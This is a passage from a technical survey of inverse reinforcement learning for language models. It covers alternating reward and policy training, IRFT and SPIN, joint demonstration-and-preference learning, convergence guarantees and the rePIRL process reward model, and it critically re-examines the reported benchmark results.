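                 minus β times its KL divergence from π_ref
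return π and r
```

While the policy is fixed, the reward step could keep widening the gap between the scores of the expert's output $y$ and the policy's output $y'$ without limit. Implementations therefore usually minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\psi(x,y) - r_\psi(x,y'))$ instead, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues explain in their October 2026 survey. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF, with the expert's output always as the winner. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, and a pair in which the expert's output scores 4 points higher gets 0.02, so pairs that the reward model already separates well have little effect on the update.

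The substitution also changes where the loop comes to rest. For a fixed policy, the best reward is now the log-odds of an ordinary classifier, $\log(\pi_E/\pi)$, plus a constant for each prompt. These go flat when the policy matches the expert, so the KL penalty would then pull the policy back towards the reference. The two forces balance at

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_E(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

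With $\beta = 1$, the policy in the earlier three-answer example would stop at 52%, 28% and 20% instead of the expert's 70%, 20% and 10%. With a small $\beta$, it would stop close to the expert's probabilities.

### When the policy lags behind

Running reinforcement learning to convergence after every reward update would take too much compute, so the policy step usually stops early. The next reward step then uses outputs from a policy that has not fully adapted to the current reward, and it keeps lowering the reward of outputs that a fully trained policy would no longer produce.

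Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the expert picks the first 70% of the time, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the correct reward gap is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. Let the reward follow the likelihood gradient with steps of size 1, and let the policy's log-odds move only a tenth of the way to their optimum after each step. The reward gap climbs to 1.98 by the eighth round because the policy still picks the first answer too rarely. The policy then overshoots, peaking at 78% around the fifteenth round before both swing back. With reward steps a tenth as large, the policy overshoots 70% by less than one percentage point.

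Convergence proofs therefore require the policy to update faster than the reward. But in practice, training the policy for longer between reward updates also gives it more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

### The first versions for language models

In 2024 Li and colleagues turned the bilevel problem into two algorithms and tested them on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. The first, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), trains a separate reward model. They used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 demonstrations, which an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model had picked as the best answers from a chat dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. RFT produced better answers than SFT on the same demonstrations, but the model that picked the demonstrations also graded the results, so the test measures quality only by that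 model's standard. In this experiment, Li and colleagues fitted the reward once on the whole dataset and then trained the policy with PPO, rather than alternating between the two.

Their second algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), saves the cost of a second model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the policy's own log-ratio can serve as the reward. The likelihood gradient becomes

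$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\right].$$

As written, this is equivalent to SFT. Probabilities sum to 1, so the second term averages to zero if the outputs $y'$ come from the current policy. IRFT differs from SFT because it uses the log-sigmoid loss and reuses each batch of generated outputs for many updates. With this reuse, the second term pushes the policy away from outputs it generated earlier.

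This made IRFT closely related to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which other researchers had published earlier in 2024 with a different motivation. SPIN starts from a game in which one player imitates the demonstrations and the other tries to tell imitations from originals. With the log-ratio as the reward, one model can play both parts. In each round, the model answers the prompts and is then updated by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The demonstration is the preferred answer in each pair, and the model's own answer is the rejected one. Li and colleagues show that IRFT with a single round of generation is the first iteration of SPIN. SPIN measures the log-ratio against the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference, so it lacks the pull back to the reference described above.

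Dropping the reward model can let the policy shift to answers that the reference policy never gives. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and never gives a third, and in the only comparison, the first answer beats the second. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can never move to the third answer. But Zeng, Viano and colleagues point out that the DPO loss is minimal for any policy that avoids the second answer, including one that mostly gives the third. SPIN uses the same kind of loss and also has no safeguard against this.

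Li and colleagues compared different numbers of generation rounds on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores are averages over six public tests, including common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics.

| Training | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 59.48 |
| SPIN, 1 round | 2 | 60.32 |
| IRFT, 5 rounds | 2 | 60.71 |
| IRFT, 8 rounds | 2 | 59.85 |
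| SPIN, 2 rounds | 4 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, 10 rounds | 4 | 61.03 |
| IRFT, 16 rounds | 4 | 60.25 |

Both methods improved on the starting model, but generating more often had no consistent benefit. After four passes, ten rounds of generation scored only 0.01 points higher than two. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the starting model scored 37.3 and every variant finished between 37.2 and 37.7.

The implicit rewards differed more. In a variant that trained only small added matrices, Li and colleagues checked how often the log-ratio was higher for the preferred answer in a preference dataset not used in training. This happened 42.6% of the time after SFT, 42.8% after one round of SPIN and 55.6% after five rounds of IRFT. Guessing would give 50%.

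### Alternating with a separate reward model

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, ran the loop with an explicit reward model for more than one round. For their first test, a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts, and a 1-billion-parameter policy learned from them. In each round they trained the reward model to score the larger model's summaries above the policy's, and then trained the policy with PPO. A GPT-4 model preferred the policy's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT, and 33% after the loop. The reward model also agreed more often with human preferences from round to round. They gave it no preference labels, but the larger model had been trained on human preferences, so some of that information probably reached the reward model through the summaries.

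The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraChat dialogues. PPO takes a lot of memory, so Zeng, Liu and colleagues used an online form of DPO for the policy step. They evaluated the policy on the same kind of six-test average and on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10. They evaluated the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

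| | Six-test average | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.03 | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 59.84 | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| IRL, 1 round | 61.73 | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| IRL, 2 rounds | 62.76 | 6.60 | 69.8% |

The second round improved all three measures, though most of the gain came in the first. SPIN reached 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round and then collapsed. It did not collapse in Li and colleagues' experiment, which used a different starting model, so the large lead over SPIN here may not hold in other settings.

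The RewardBench average also hides a drop in accuracy on safety questions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning, but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, about what guessing would give. A reward model that had learned a general sense of quality from the dialogues should not have got worse on safety questions.

### Adding preference labels

Because both kinds of data can train a reward model, one reward model can learn from both at once. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, call this alignment with integrated human feedback (AIHF). It adds the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the preference pairs $\mathcal{P}$ to the bilevel objective:

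$$\max_\psi\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi^*_\psi(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y^+) - r_\psi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the demonstrations count, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary RLHF. The loop is the same, except that the reward step now compares both expert outputs with rollouts and preferred answers with rejected ones.

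A small example shows what the joint objective is meant to fix. Two answers are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split 50 to 50, and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. The usual pipeline learns a 50–50 policy by SFT, learns from the comparisons a reward that favours the first answer by 6 to 4, and multiplies the two. The result is 60%, as if the hundred demonstrations did not exist. Joint training pools the 110 observations and gets 56/110, or 51%. If the noise is in the demonstrations instead, with ten demonstrations and a hundred comparisons, the two methods again give 60% and 51%. (This assumes $\beta = 1$ and weights that match the amounts of data.)

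The 2024 experiments used simulated robots and language models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters. With 10,000 expert demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons of mediocre behaviour, the robots did much better under AIHF than under RLHF. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Zeng, Viano and colleagues report that the joint reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, against 71.2% for one trained on preferences alone. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 56.6% to 55.4%. This comparison supports mixing the two kinds of data, but it doesn't test the alternation because the rejected outputs for the demonstrations came from the unchanged starting model.

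### What the proofs guarantee

Li and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for both of their algorithms. Let $T$ be the number of times the policy generates fresh outputs and $K$ the number of reward updates after each. With suitable step sizes, the smallest expected squared gradient that training reaches is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

So the gradient goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves the likelihood to first order. The reward at that point need not be the best one, or even a good one. Li and colleagues concede that "it is not clear what the policy converges to". The second term comes from stale outputs and shrinks only with more rounds, so with a single round, as in the RFT experiment, the theorem does not guarantee convergence however long training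 lasts.

The proof also assumes that every output has at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$, that the policy's probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that RFT's policy step reaches its optimum. The first assumption makes the bound useless for text, because the least likely 100-token output must have a probability below $10^{-510}$ and the constants in the bound grow with the fourth power of $1/\pi_{\min}$.

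Zeng, Liu and colleagues bounded a different error, which comes from having only a finite set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $C_r$ and the reference policy's log-probabilities never fall below $C_p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated likelihood differs from the true one by at most

$$(C_r - C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2|\mathcal{D}|}}.$$

For 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.014. But long texts can easily have log-probabilities of −1,000, which makes the bound about 14 and could hide large differences between reward models. The formula also has no term for the reward model's flexibility, so it covers a reward function chosen in advance, not one fitted to the same demonstrations.

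More recent theory covers bilevel reinforcement learning with any smooth upper-level objective, where the Hessian no longer drops out. For example, if annotators compare outputs from the current policy, changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the comparisons they see. An alternating algorithm that ignores this effect can get stuck. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) accounts for it with a second policy. The first policy maximises the current reward, and the second maximises the reward minus a small multiple $w$ of the upper-level loss. The reward update then includes the difference between the two policies' average reward gradients, divided by $w$. This term raises the reward for the second policy's behaviour and lowers it for the first's. As $w$ shrinks, the update approaches the true gradient.

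All these updates run in a single loop, and none has to finish before the next starts. The loop stays stable because the reward's step size shrinks faster than the policy's. At iteration $k$ the reward's step size is proportional to $k^{-2/3}$ and the policy's to $k^{-1/2}$, so after a million iterations the reward's has shrunk ten times as much. If the policy's objective includes a fixed entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour much as a KL penalty does, the squared gradient falls at a rate of about $k^{-1/3}$, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many iterations. If the bonus fades to zero, so that the loop solves the original problem without it, the rate drops to $k^{-1/10}$ and the same reduction takes ten billion times as many iterations.

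These guarantees need stronger conditions than a large language model can meet:

- The policy is a table with a separate number for every action in every state. A language model shares its parameters across all texts.
- Training can start from any state, and the policy keeps returning to every state. A text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state before the next prompt.
- The Hessian of the policy's objective is invertible everywhere. Even the table fails this as written, because adding the same number to all the scores in one state leaves the policy unchanged.
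- The objective satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the distance from the best value. This rules out flat regions where training could stall early. In the tabular case, the multiple shrinks with the square of the smallest action probability, which for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can be no more than 1/128,000.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues also tested the algorithm on four-layer transformers that learned to write cheerful tweets. The algorithm did better than simple alternation and standard RLHF, but they switched off the entropy bonus, so their theorems do not apply to this experiment.

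These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop can converge without meeting any of them. Whether it does so for large models is still an empirical question, and the experiments have been short. Zeng, Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model went through two alternations of policy and reward updates. By comparison, the simulated robots trained with AIHF went through roughly 400 to 600, with 5,000 policy steps between reward updates and two to three million steps in total.

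## How can rewards for single reasoning steps be learned from an expert's solutions?

The alternating methods of 2024 and 2025 gave each chat answer a single score. Scoring the separate steps of a long solution requires a process reward model (PRM), which normally needs costly labels marking each step as right or wrong. rePIRL, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, doesn't need these labels. It runs the IRL loop on an expert's unlabeled worked solutions to train a reward model that scores every token.

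### From token scores to a likelihood

The reward model reads the prompt and the text so far, which together make up the state $s_t$, and gives the next token $y_t$ a score $r_\phi(s_t,y_t)$. To connect these scores with the demonstrations, Wu and colleagues imagine a hidden label for each token, which is 1 if the token came from the expert and 0 if it came from a worse policy. They assume that the probability of a 1 is proportional to $\exp(r_\phi(s_t,y_t))$. Multiplying these factors along a solution adds up the scores in the exponent, so the average log-likelihood of the expert's solutions is, up to constants,

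$$J(\phi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_i \sum_t r_\phi(s_{i,t},y_{i,t}) - \log Z(\phi).$$

This is the maximum-entropy likelihood again, except that a solution's reward is now the sum of its token scores and the formula has no reference policy. Without a reference policy, the default is random text, so the scores have to account for everything that separates an expert's solution from random text, including spelling and grammar.

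The partition function $Z$ is as far out of reach as before, so rePIRL estimates its gradient from rollouts, as guided cost learning did for robots:

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t \nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_{i,t},y_{i,t}) - \frac{\sum_j w_j \sum_t \nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_{j,t},y_{j,t})}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r_\phi(s_{j,t},y_{j,t})\right)}{\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_{j,t}\mid s_{j,t})}$$

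Here $i$ runs over the expert's solutions, $j$ runs over the rollouts of the current policy $\pi_\theta$, and $w_j$ is the importance weight.

The weights become extreme on long texts. If two 500-token rollouts have equal total rewards but the policy gives them log-probabilities of −150 and −160, the second gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of the first. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights is equivalent to taking a softmax over total reward minus log-probability. Computing the softmax directly avoids numbers as large as $e^{160}$, but it doesn't reduce the imbalance between the rollouts.

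### How a step gets its own score

The likelihood depends only on each solution's total reward, so moving a point of reward from a solution's third token to its seventh leaves the objective unchanged. Information about single steps has to come from comparing solutions that share some of their parts.

In the earlier problem about Ann's notebooks, the right answer is £4 per child. The expert's solution is 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8, 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and a failed rollout is 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 6, 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The first step is in both, so the updates that raise and lower its score cancel out. The score of "20 − 12 = 8" rises and that of "20 − 12 = 6" falls. The score of "6 ÷ 2 = 3" also falls, even though the division is correct, because that step appears only in the failed rollout. A PRM that learns this way will tend to give low scores to a mistake and to every step after it.

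The cancellation works only if the reward model treats the two opening lines as the same step. If the expert always writes "Total cost:" and the policy always writes "The notebooks cost", the reward model can raise the reward for the expert's line and lower it for the policy's based on wording alone, without learning any arithmetic.

### What the policy maximises

The policy's objective adds an entropy bonus to the learned reward:

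$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_\phi(s_t,y_t)\right] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

Without the bonus, the best policy would always choose the single best token, and Wu and colleagues feared that a language model trained this way would degenerate. (Their equation drops a minus sign when it expands the entropy. Taken literally, it would reward the policy for becoming more certain.)

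The best policy under this objective doesn't simply prefer tokens with high scores. It chooses token $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a')}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the token's own score plus the value $V^*$ of the state it leads to. Suppose one token scores 1 and leads to a state worth 0, while another scores 0 and leads to a state worth 2. With $\beta = 1$, the policy chooses the second token 73% of the time. A dull line that sets up the rest of a proof can therefore be worth writing even if the PRM gives it a low score.

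### One round of the algorithm

In practice each round of rePIRL goes like this:

```
for each batch of problems:
    1. sample n solutions to each problem from the policy
    2. fetch the expert's solutions to the same problems
    3. pool the two sets
    4. check every solution with the verifier (1 = right, 0 = wrong)
    5. average the token scores over each solution
    6. give each wrong rollout the weight w = exp(reward) / probability
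    7. loss = weighted mean score of the wrong rollouts
              - mean score of the expert solutions
    8. update the reward model to reduce the loss
    9. score the rollouts with the updated reward model
   10. update the policy with RLOO
```

Wu and colleagues set $n$ to 4 and collected four expert solutions per problem, so the expert and policy solutions start out equal in number. Lines 4 to 8 are the reward step, and lines 9 and 10 are the policy step. The reward model is a separate network that starts as a copy of the policy's base model, with an extra output layer that produces the scores. With 7,000 problems, batches of 128 and two passes over the data, the loop runs about 110 times, compared with two in the chat experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

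Line 10 leaves open how token scores enter RLOO, which normally compares one reward per rollout. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, give a formula for this. Their method, PRIME, learns token rewards without demonstrations. It trains a language model so that the log-ratio between this model and a reference model predicts whether the verifier will accept a solution, and each token's share of the log-ratio becomes its reward. The credit for token $t$ of a rollout is then

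$$A_t = \sum_{s\ge t}\big(r(y_s) - b\big) + \big(r_o - b_o\big),$$

where $r_o$ is the verifier's outcome reward, and $b$ and $b_o$ are the average token reward and average outcome reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. (The full version can also discount later tokens.) Cui and colleagues compute the two parts separately because mixing their raw values can make training numerically unstable.

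In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues also gave the policy both kinds of reward, weighting outcome and process rewards 1 to 0.05 for the smaller policy and 1 to 0.1 for the larger. Suppose a failed solution has three steps with scores of +1, −1 and 0, and is compared with three other rollouts, one of which is correct and whose step scores average zero. By PRIME's formula, the outcome part is −0.33 for every step, and the process part is 0, −1 and 0. At a weight of 0.05, the total credit is −0.33, −0.38 and −0.33. If the PRM's scores are on roughly this scale, most of the credit still comes from the verifier, and the PRM makes a small correction.

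### Where the algorithm leaves the derivation

The derivation adds up the token scores of a solution, while line 5 averages them. A sum depends heavily on length. If the reward model gave every token an extra 0.01, a 3,000-token solution would gain 27 points more than a 300-token solution, whatever they contained. Averaging removes that advantage, but the loss is then no longer the likelihood, because a token in a long solution counts for less than a token in a short one.

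Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on human step labels and used it to train Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed almost at once. In one of their examples, the solution opens with three steps of general thinking, which the PRM scores well, followed by calculations that contain mistakes. Summing pushed the policy towards writing the thinking and leaving out the calculations. When they scored a solution by its worst step instead, training with the PRM alone matched the performance of training with a verifier in about 30% as many training steps.

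An average lies between these two choices. If nine of ten steps score +1 and one scores −1, the average is 0.8 and the minimum is −1, so a policy trained on averages can still get a high reward for a solution that contains a bad step.

The other departure from the derivation is to count the policy's correct rollouts as additional expert data. The derivation counts them as policy output, so the reward step lowers their scores along with those of failures. As the policy improves, more of its rollouts resemble the expert's solutions, and training pushes the scores of nearly identical texts in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues made the change after seeing unstable training in their first experiments, and they report that training became more stable and the final policy better. Only failures still count as policy output, so line 6 computes weights for failures alone. The change also makes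 wording less useful as a cue, because some of the positive examples are now in the policy's own style.

The drawback is that the verifier now labels the PRM's training data as well as rewarding the policy, so the PRM learns partly from the expert and partly from a check on the final answer. The two sides of the gradient also no longer cancel when the policy matches the expert. As long as the policy makes some mistakes, the reward step keeps widening the gap between the rewards for right and wrong solutions.

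The loss in rePIRL also puts no limit on the gap between the scores of right and wrong solutions. Once the reward model can separate the two in a batch, it can keep reducing the loss by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. Guided cost learning avoided this by adding the demonstrations to the pool of rollouts, whereas rePIRL removes the good rollouts from the pool. Only the optimiser's settings limit the growth of the scores. Training is short, large gradients are clipped, and the reward model's learning rate is $3\times10^{-8}$, compared with $5\times10^{-7}$ for the policy. The convergence proofs also require the reward model to learn more slowly than the policy.

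### The main comparison

Wu and colleagues drew 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems from the dataset behind PRIME, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each. They also used PRIME's filter to keep only problems that the policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The policies were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each policy on mathematics first and then on programming, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. The policy gave one answer per problem, always picking its most probable next token.

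The main baseline is RLOO with the verifier's reward and no PRM. Another baseline is the PRM from Math-Shepherd, an earlier method that labels steps by generating completions from them. The figures are average percentages of problems solved.

| | Maths, 3B | Coding, 3B | Maths, 4B | Coding, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
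| Behaviour cloning, then RLOO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column. For mathematics at 3B, its lead over RLOO in this table is 1.8 points, but Wu and colleagues give it as 2.8 in their text. The difference comes from their comparison of policy algorithms, which has another set of RLOO scores: 60.1, 3.3, 25.7, 35.2 and 29.1. The average beside these scores is again 31.7, but they actually average 30.7, and 33.5 minus 30.7 is 2.8. The main table's scores do average 31.7, so 1.8 is the right figure for the main comparison.

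Even that lead rests on very few problems. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, and AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, has only 30 of them. The sizes of the others appear in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), and the percentages convert into numbers of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Problems | RLOO, 3B | rePIRL, 3B | RLOO, 4B | rePIRL, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 318 | 312 | 365 | 364 |
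| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 71 | 74 | 81 | 91 |
| AMC | 83 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 200 | 198 | 268 | 287 |
| Total | 1,560 | 620 | 619 | 750 | 783 |

At 3B, RLOO solved one more problem than rePIRL. Two AIME problems supply 1.3 of the 1.8 points in the average, and the starting model already solved three AIME problems before any training. At 4B the lead is more solid, at 33 problems, most of them from the two large benchmarks OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. (One entry is approximate. Wu and colleagues report 16.0% on AIME for rePIRL at 4B, but a single answer to each of 30 problems can give 13.3% or 16.7% and nothing in between.)

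Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how unreliable such small benchmarks are. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the largest on AIME and AMC. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Always picking the most probable token makes a test repeatable, but a slightly different policy could still gain or lose a problem or two by luck. For a sense of scale, Cui and colleagues' PRIME model scored 20.0%, 13.3%, 20.0% and 16.7% on AIME at four successive training checkpoints, while its average over seven benchmarks rose from 36.8% to 41.7%.

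Wu and colleagues also averaged scores over 16 sampled answers per problem, which is a better test, and the leads shrank. rePIRL scored 30.8 against 30.1 for RLOO with the 3B model, and 38.5 against 37.5 for PRIME with the 4B model. Their tables don't include the variation between training runs, so a difference of one point or less could come from the random seed.

For programming, rePIRL's gains come mainly from LeetCode, a set of interview-style exercises. The 3B policy scored 35.0% there with rePIRL and 28.9% with RLOO, and the 4B policy scored 52.2% and 46.1%. On LiveCodeBench, the 4B policy scored 27.0% before training, 27.5% after rePIRL and 24.9% after RLOO, so most of rePIRL's advantage on that benchmark exists because RLOO made the policy worse.

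It is also unclear how strong the baselines are. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on the same seven benchmarks after 240 training steps, compared with 36.9% for RLOO. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, PRIME scored lower than RLOO in mathematics at 3 billion parameters and in programming at 4 billion. Wu and colleagues used each baseline's default settings where they existed, and settings chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model may work poorly for smaller ones.

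Behaviour cloning on Claude's solutions did worse still, leaving both policies below their starting scores in both subjects. Running RLOO after cloning lifted the 4B policy above its starting scores but not the 3B policy, and the combination did worse than RLOO alone in every column. Hochlehnert and colleagues, by contrast, found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave steady gains across benchmarks. In this comparison, rePIRL got more out of the 28,000 mathematics solutions than one particular cloning run did, but a cloning run with better settings or longer traces might have closed much of the gap.

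### Using the reward model again

Finn, Levine and Abbeel trained new policies for their almond-pouring robot on the finished cost function, and the robot did badly. Wu and colleagues had more success reusing their process reward model (PRM), which they did in three ways, all with the 4-billion-parameter model.

They froze the PRM and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on new problems from the MATH dataset, with the PRM's scores as the only reward. The new policy improved substantially on MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench, and came close to a policy trained with RLOO on the verifier's reward. So the frozen scores were good enough to learn from, and the policy's performance did not collapse from exploiting errors in them. However, the conditions were favourable. The new policy started from the same model as the old one, so its rollouts were much like those the PRM had already learned to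 score, and the subject was still mathematics. The PRM had also learned from the verifier's judgements during its own training, even though the new policy was not trained on them directly.

They also used the PRM to choose among several answers to the same AIME problem by picking the one with the highest average token score. The usual alternative is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. If 3 of 16 samples reach the right answer and 6 agree on the same wrong one, voting fails, but a good PRM can still give one of the three the highest score. The PRM beat voting, and its lead held as the number of samples grew, though this test also had only 30 problems. A PRM could also rank proofs or essays, which have no short final answer to vote on, but this test did not include any.

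The most convincing use of a PRM is on hard problems. Wu and colleagues collected MATH problems that the starting model failed to solve and trained on those alone. Outcome rewards are nearly useless on such problems. If the policy has a 2% chance of solving a problem, all four of its rollouts fail 92% of the time. They then all earn 0, so their RLOO advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A PRM can still give a higher reward to a failed rollout that set up the right equation than to one that misread the question. Accuracy stayed low for a long time with the outcome reward, whereas with the PRM it began to rise early and ended higher.

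### Changing the reward model, the teacher and the policy algorithm

The results depend on the size of the reward model, which was as large as the policy in the main experiments. When Wu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model for the 3B policy, its mathematics average fell from 33.5 to 31.8. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the 4B policy's average fell from 41.6 to 38.7. Both averages are still above RLOO's, as they point out, but only by 0.1 and 0.3 points, and the 4B average is below PRIME's 39.3. Despite its higher average, the 3B policy with the small reward model solved 583 problems, 37 fewer than RLOO.

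Nearly all of rePIRL's advantage disappears when the reward model is about half the size of the policy. This is unexpected if judging a solution is easier than writing one, because a small judge should then do well. Scoring each token as it arrives may be harder than judging a finished answer, because the reward model has to judge from the beginning of a solution whether it is going well.

The choice of teacher mattered less, since solutions from DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, gave mathematics results close to those from Claude's solutions. Both teachers are far stronger than a 3-billion-parameter policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the teacher is only slightly better than the policy or is often wrong.

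For the policy step, Wu and colleagues compared RLOO, GRPO and PPO, changing only how they turn rewards into credit. Adding the PRM's scores improved all three. RLOO gave the best results, and PPO gained very little despite the extra computation its second network needs. That network may have helped so little because it has to predict rewards that change every time the reward model is updated. GRPO and RLOO compare rollouts that the current reward model has just scored, so they have no outdated predictions to correct.

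## How little must be known about the expert?

Wu and colleagues describe rePIRL as learning a PRM with "the minimal required assumptions", by which they mean assumptions about the expert. rePIRL does assume little about the expert. It trains on solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in advance, without calling Claude again or using its token probabilities. The same loop could run on solutions written by people. But rePIRL also checks final answers, which some other methods don't need to do.

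### What a method may ask for

The strongest requirement a method could have is knowledge of the expert's reward function. An engineer may know it if the expert is a model trained with a verifier, but not if the expert is a person. Some methods query the expert during training, for instance to finish a half-written solution, and others use the probability that the expert gave to each token. People can't report such probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model often withhold them. Reasoning traces can be missing too, since published answers rarely include them.

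Some methods also require labels. Annotators can mark single steps as right or wrong or choose the better of two outputs, and a verifier can check final answers. Using a verifier requires knowledge about the task rather than the expert, but it limits a method to tasks that have one. Finally, a method can assume that the expert behaves near-optimally. This assumption requires no extra data, but it may be false.

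The table below compares eight methods. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automatic step labels used in one of rePIRL's baselines. Three other methods are named here for the first time, and all run the IRL loop. R-AIRL (Fanconi and colleagues) learns scores for tokens from reasoning traces. RARO (Cai and colleagues) trains a critic that receives the expert's answer alongside the policy's, while RAL (Bou and colleagues) trains a judge that receives one answer at a time.

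| Method | Expert outputs | Preference labels | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Outputs, with reasoning if the policy is to copy it | No | No |
| DPO | None | Yes | No |
| Math-Shepherd | None | No | Known answers, plus a model to finish partial solutions |
| PRIME | None | No | Verifier |
| rePIRL | Full worked solutions | No | Verifier |
| R-AIRL | Full reasoning traces | No | Agreement with the expert's answer |
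| RARO | Final answers | No | No |
| RAL | Final answers | No | No |

None of the eight needs the expert's reward function, the expert's token probabilities or step labels made by hand. Wu and colleagues overstate the requirements of DPO and the Math-Shepherd family when they list both as needing the expert's reward and access to the expert. DPO needs token probabilities from a reference policy, but this is normally an earlier copy of the model being trained. Math-Shepherd needs a model that can finish solutions, and Wang and colleagues used LLemma-7B, an open model of modest size. Wu and colleagues' comparison also leaves out reasoning traces and correctness checks, both of which rePIRL needs and RARO and RAL do without.

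### DPO and DQO as special cases

Wu and colleagues support their claim with four propositions meant to show that DPO, DQO, Math-Shepherd and PRIME all follow from rePIRL's framework under further assumptions.

Proposition 1 is about DPO. The policy step in rePIRL maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. If the reward contains an extra term, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, then

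$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

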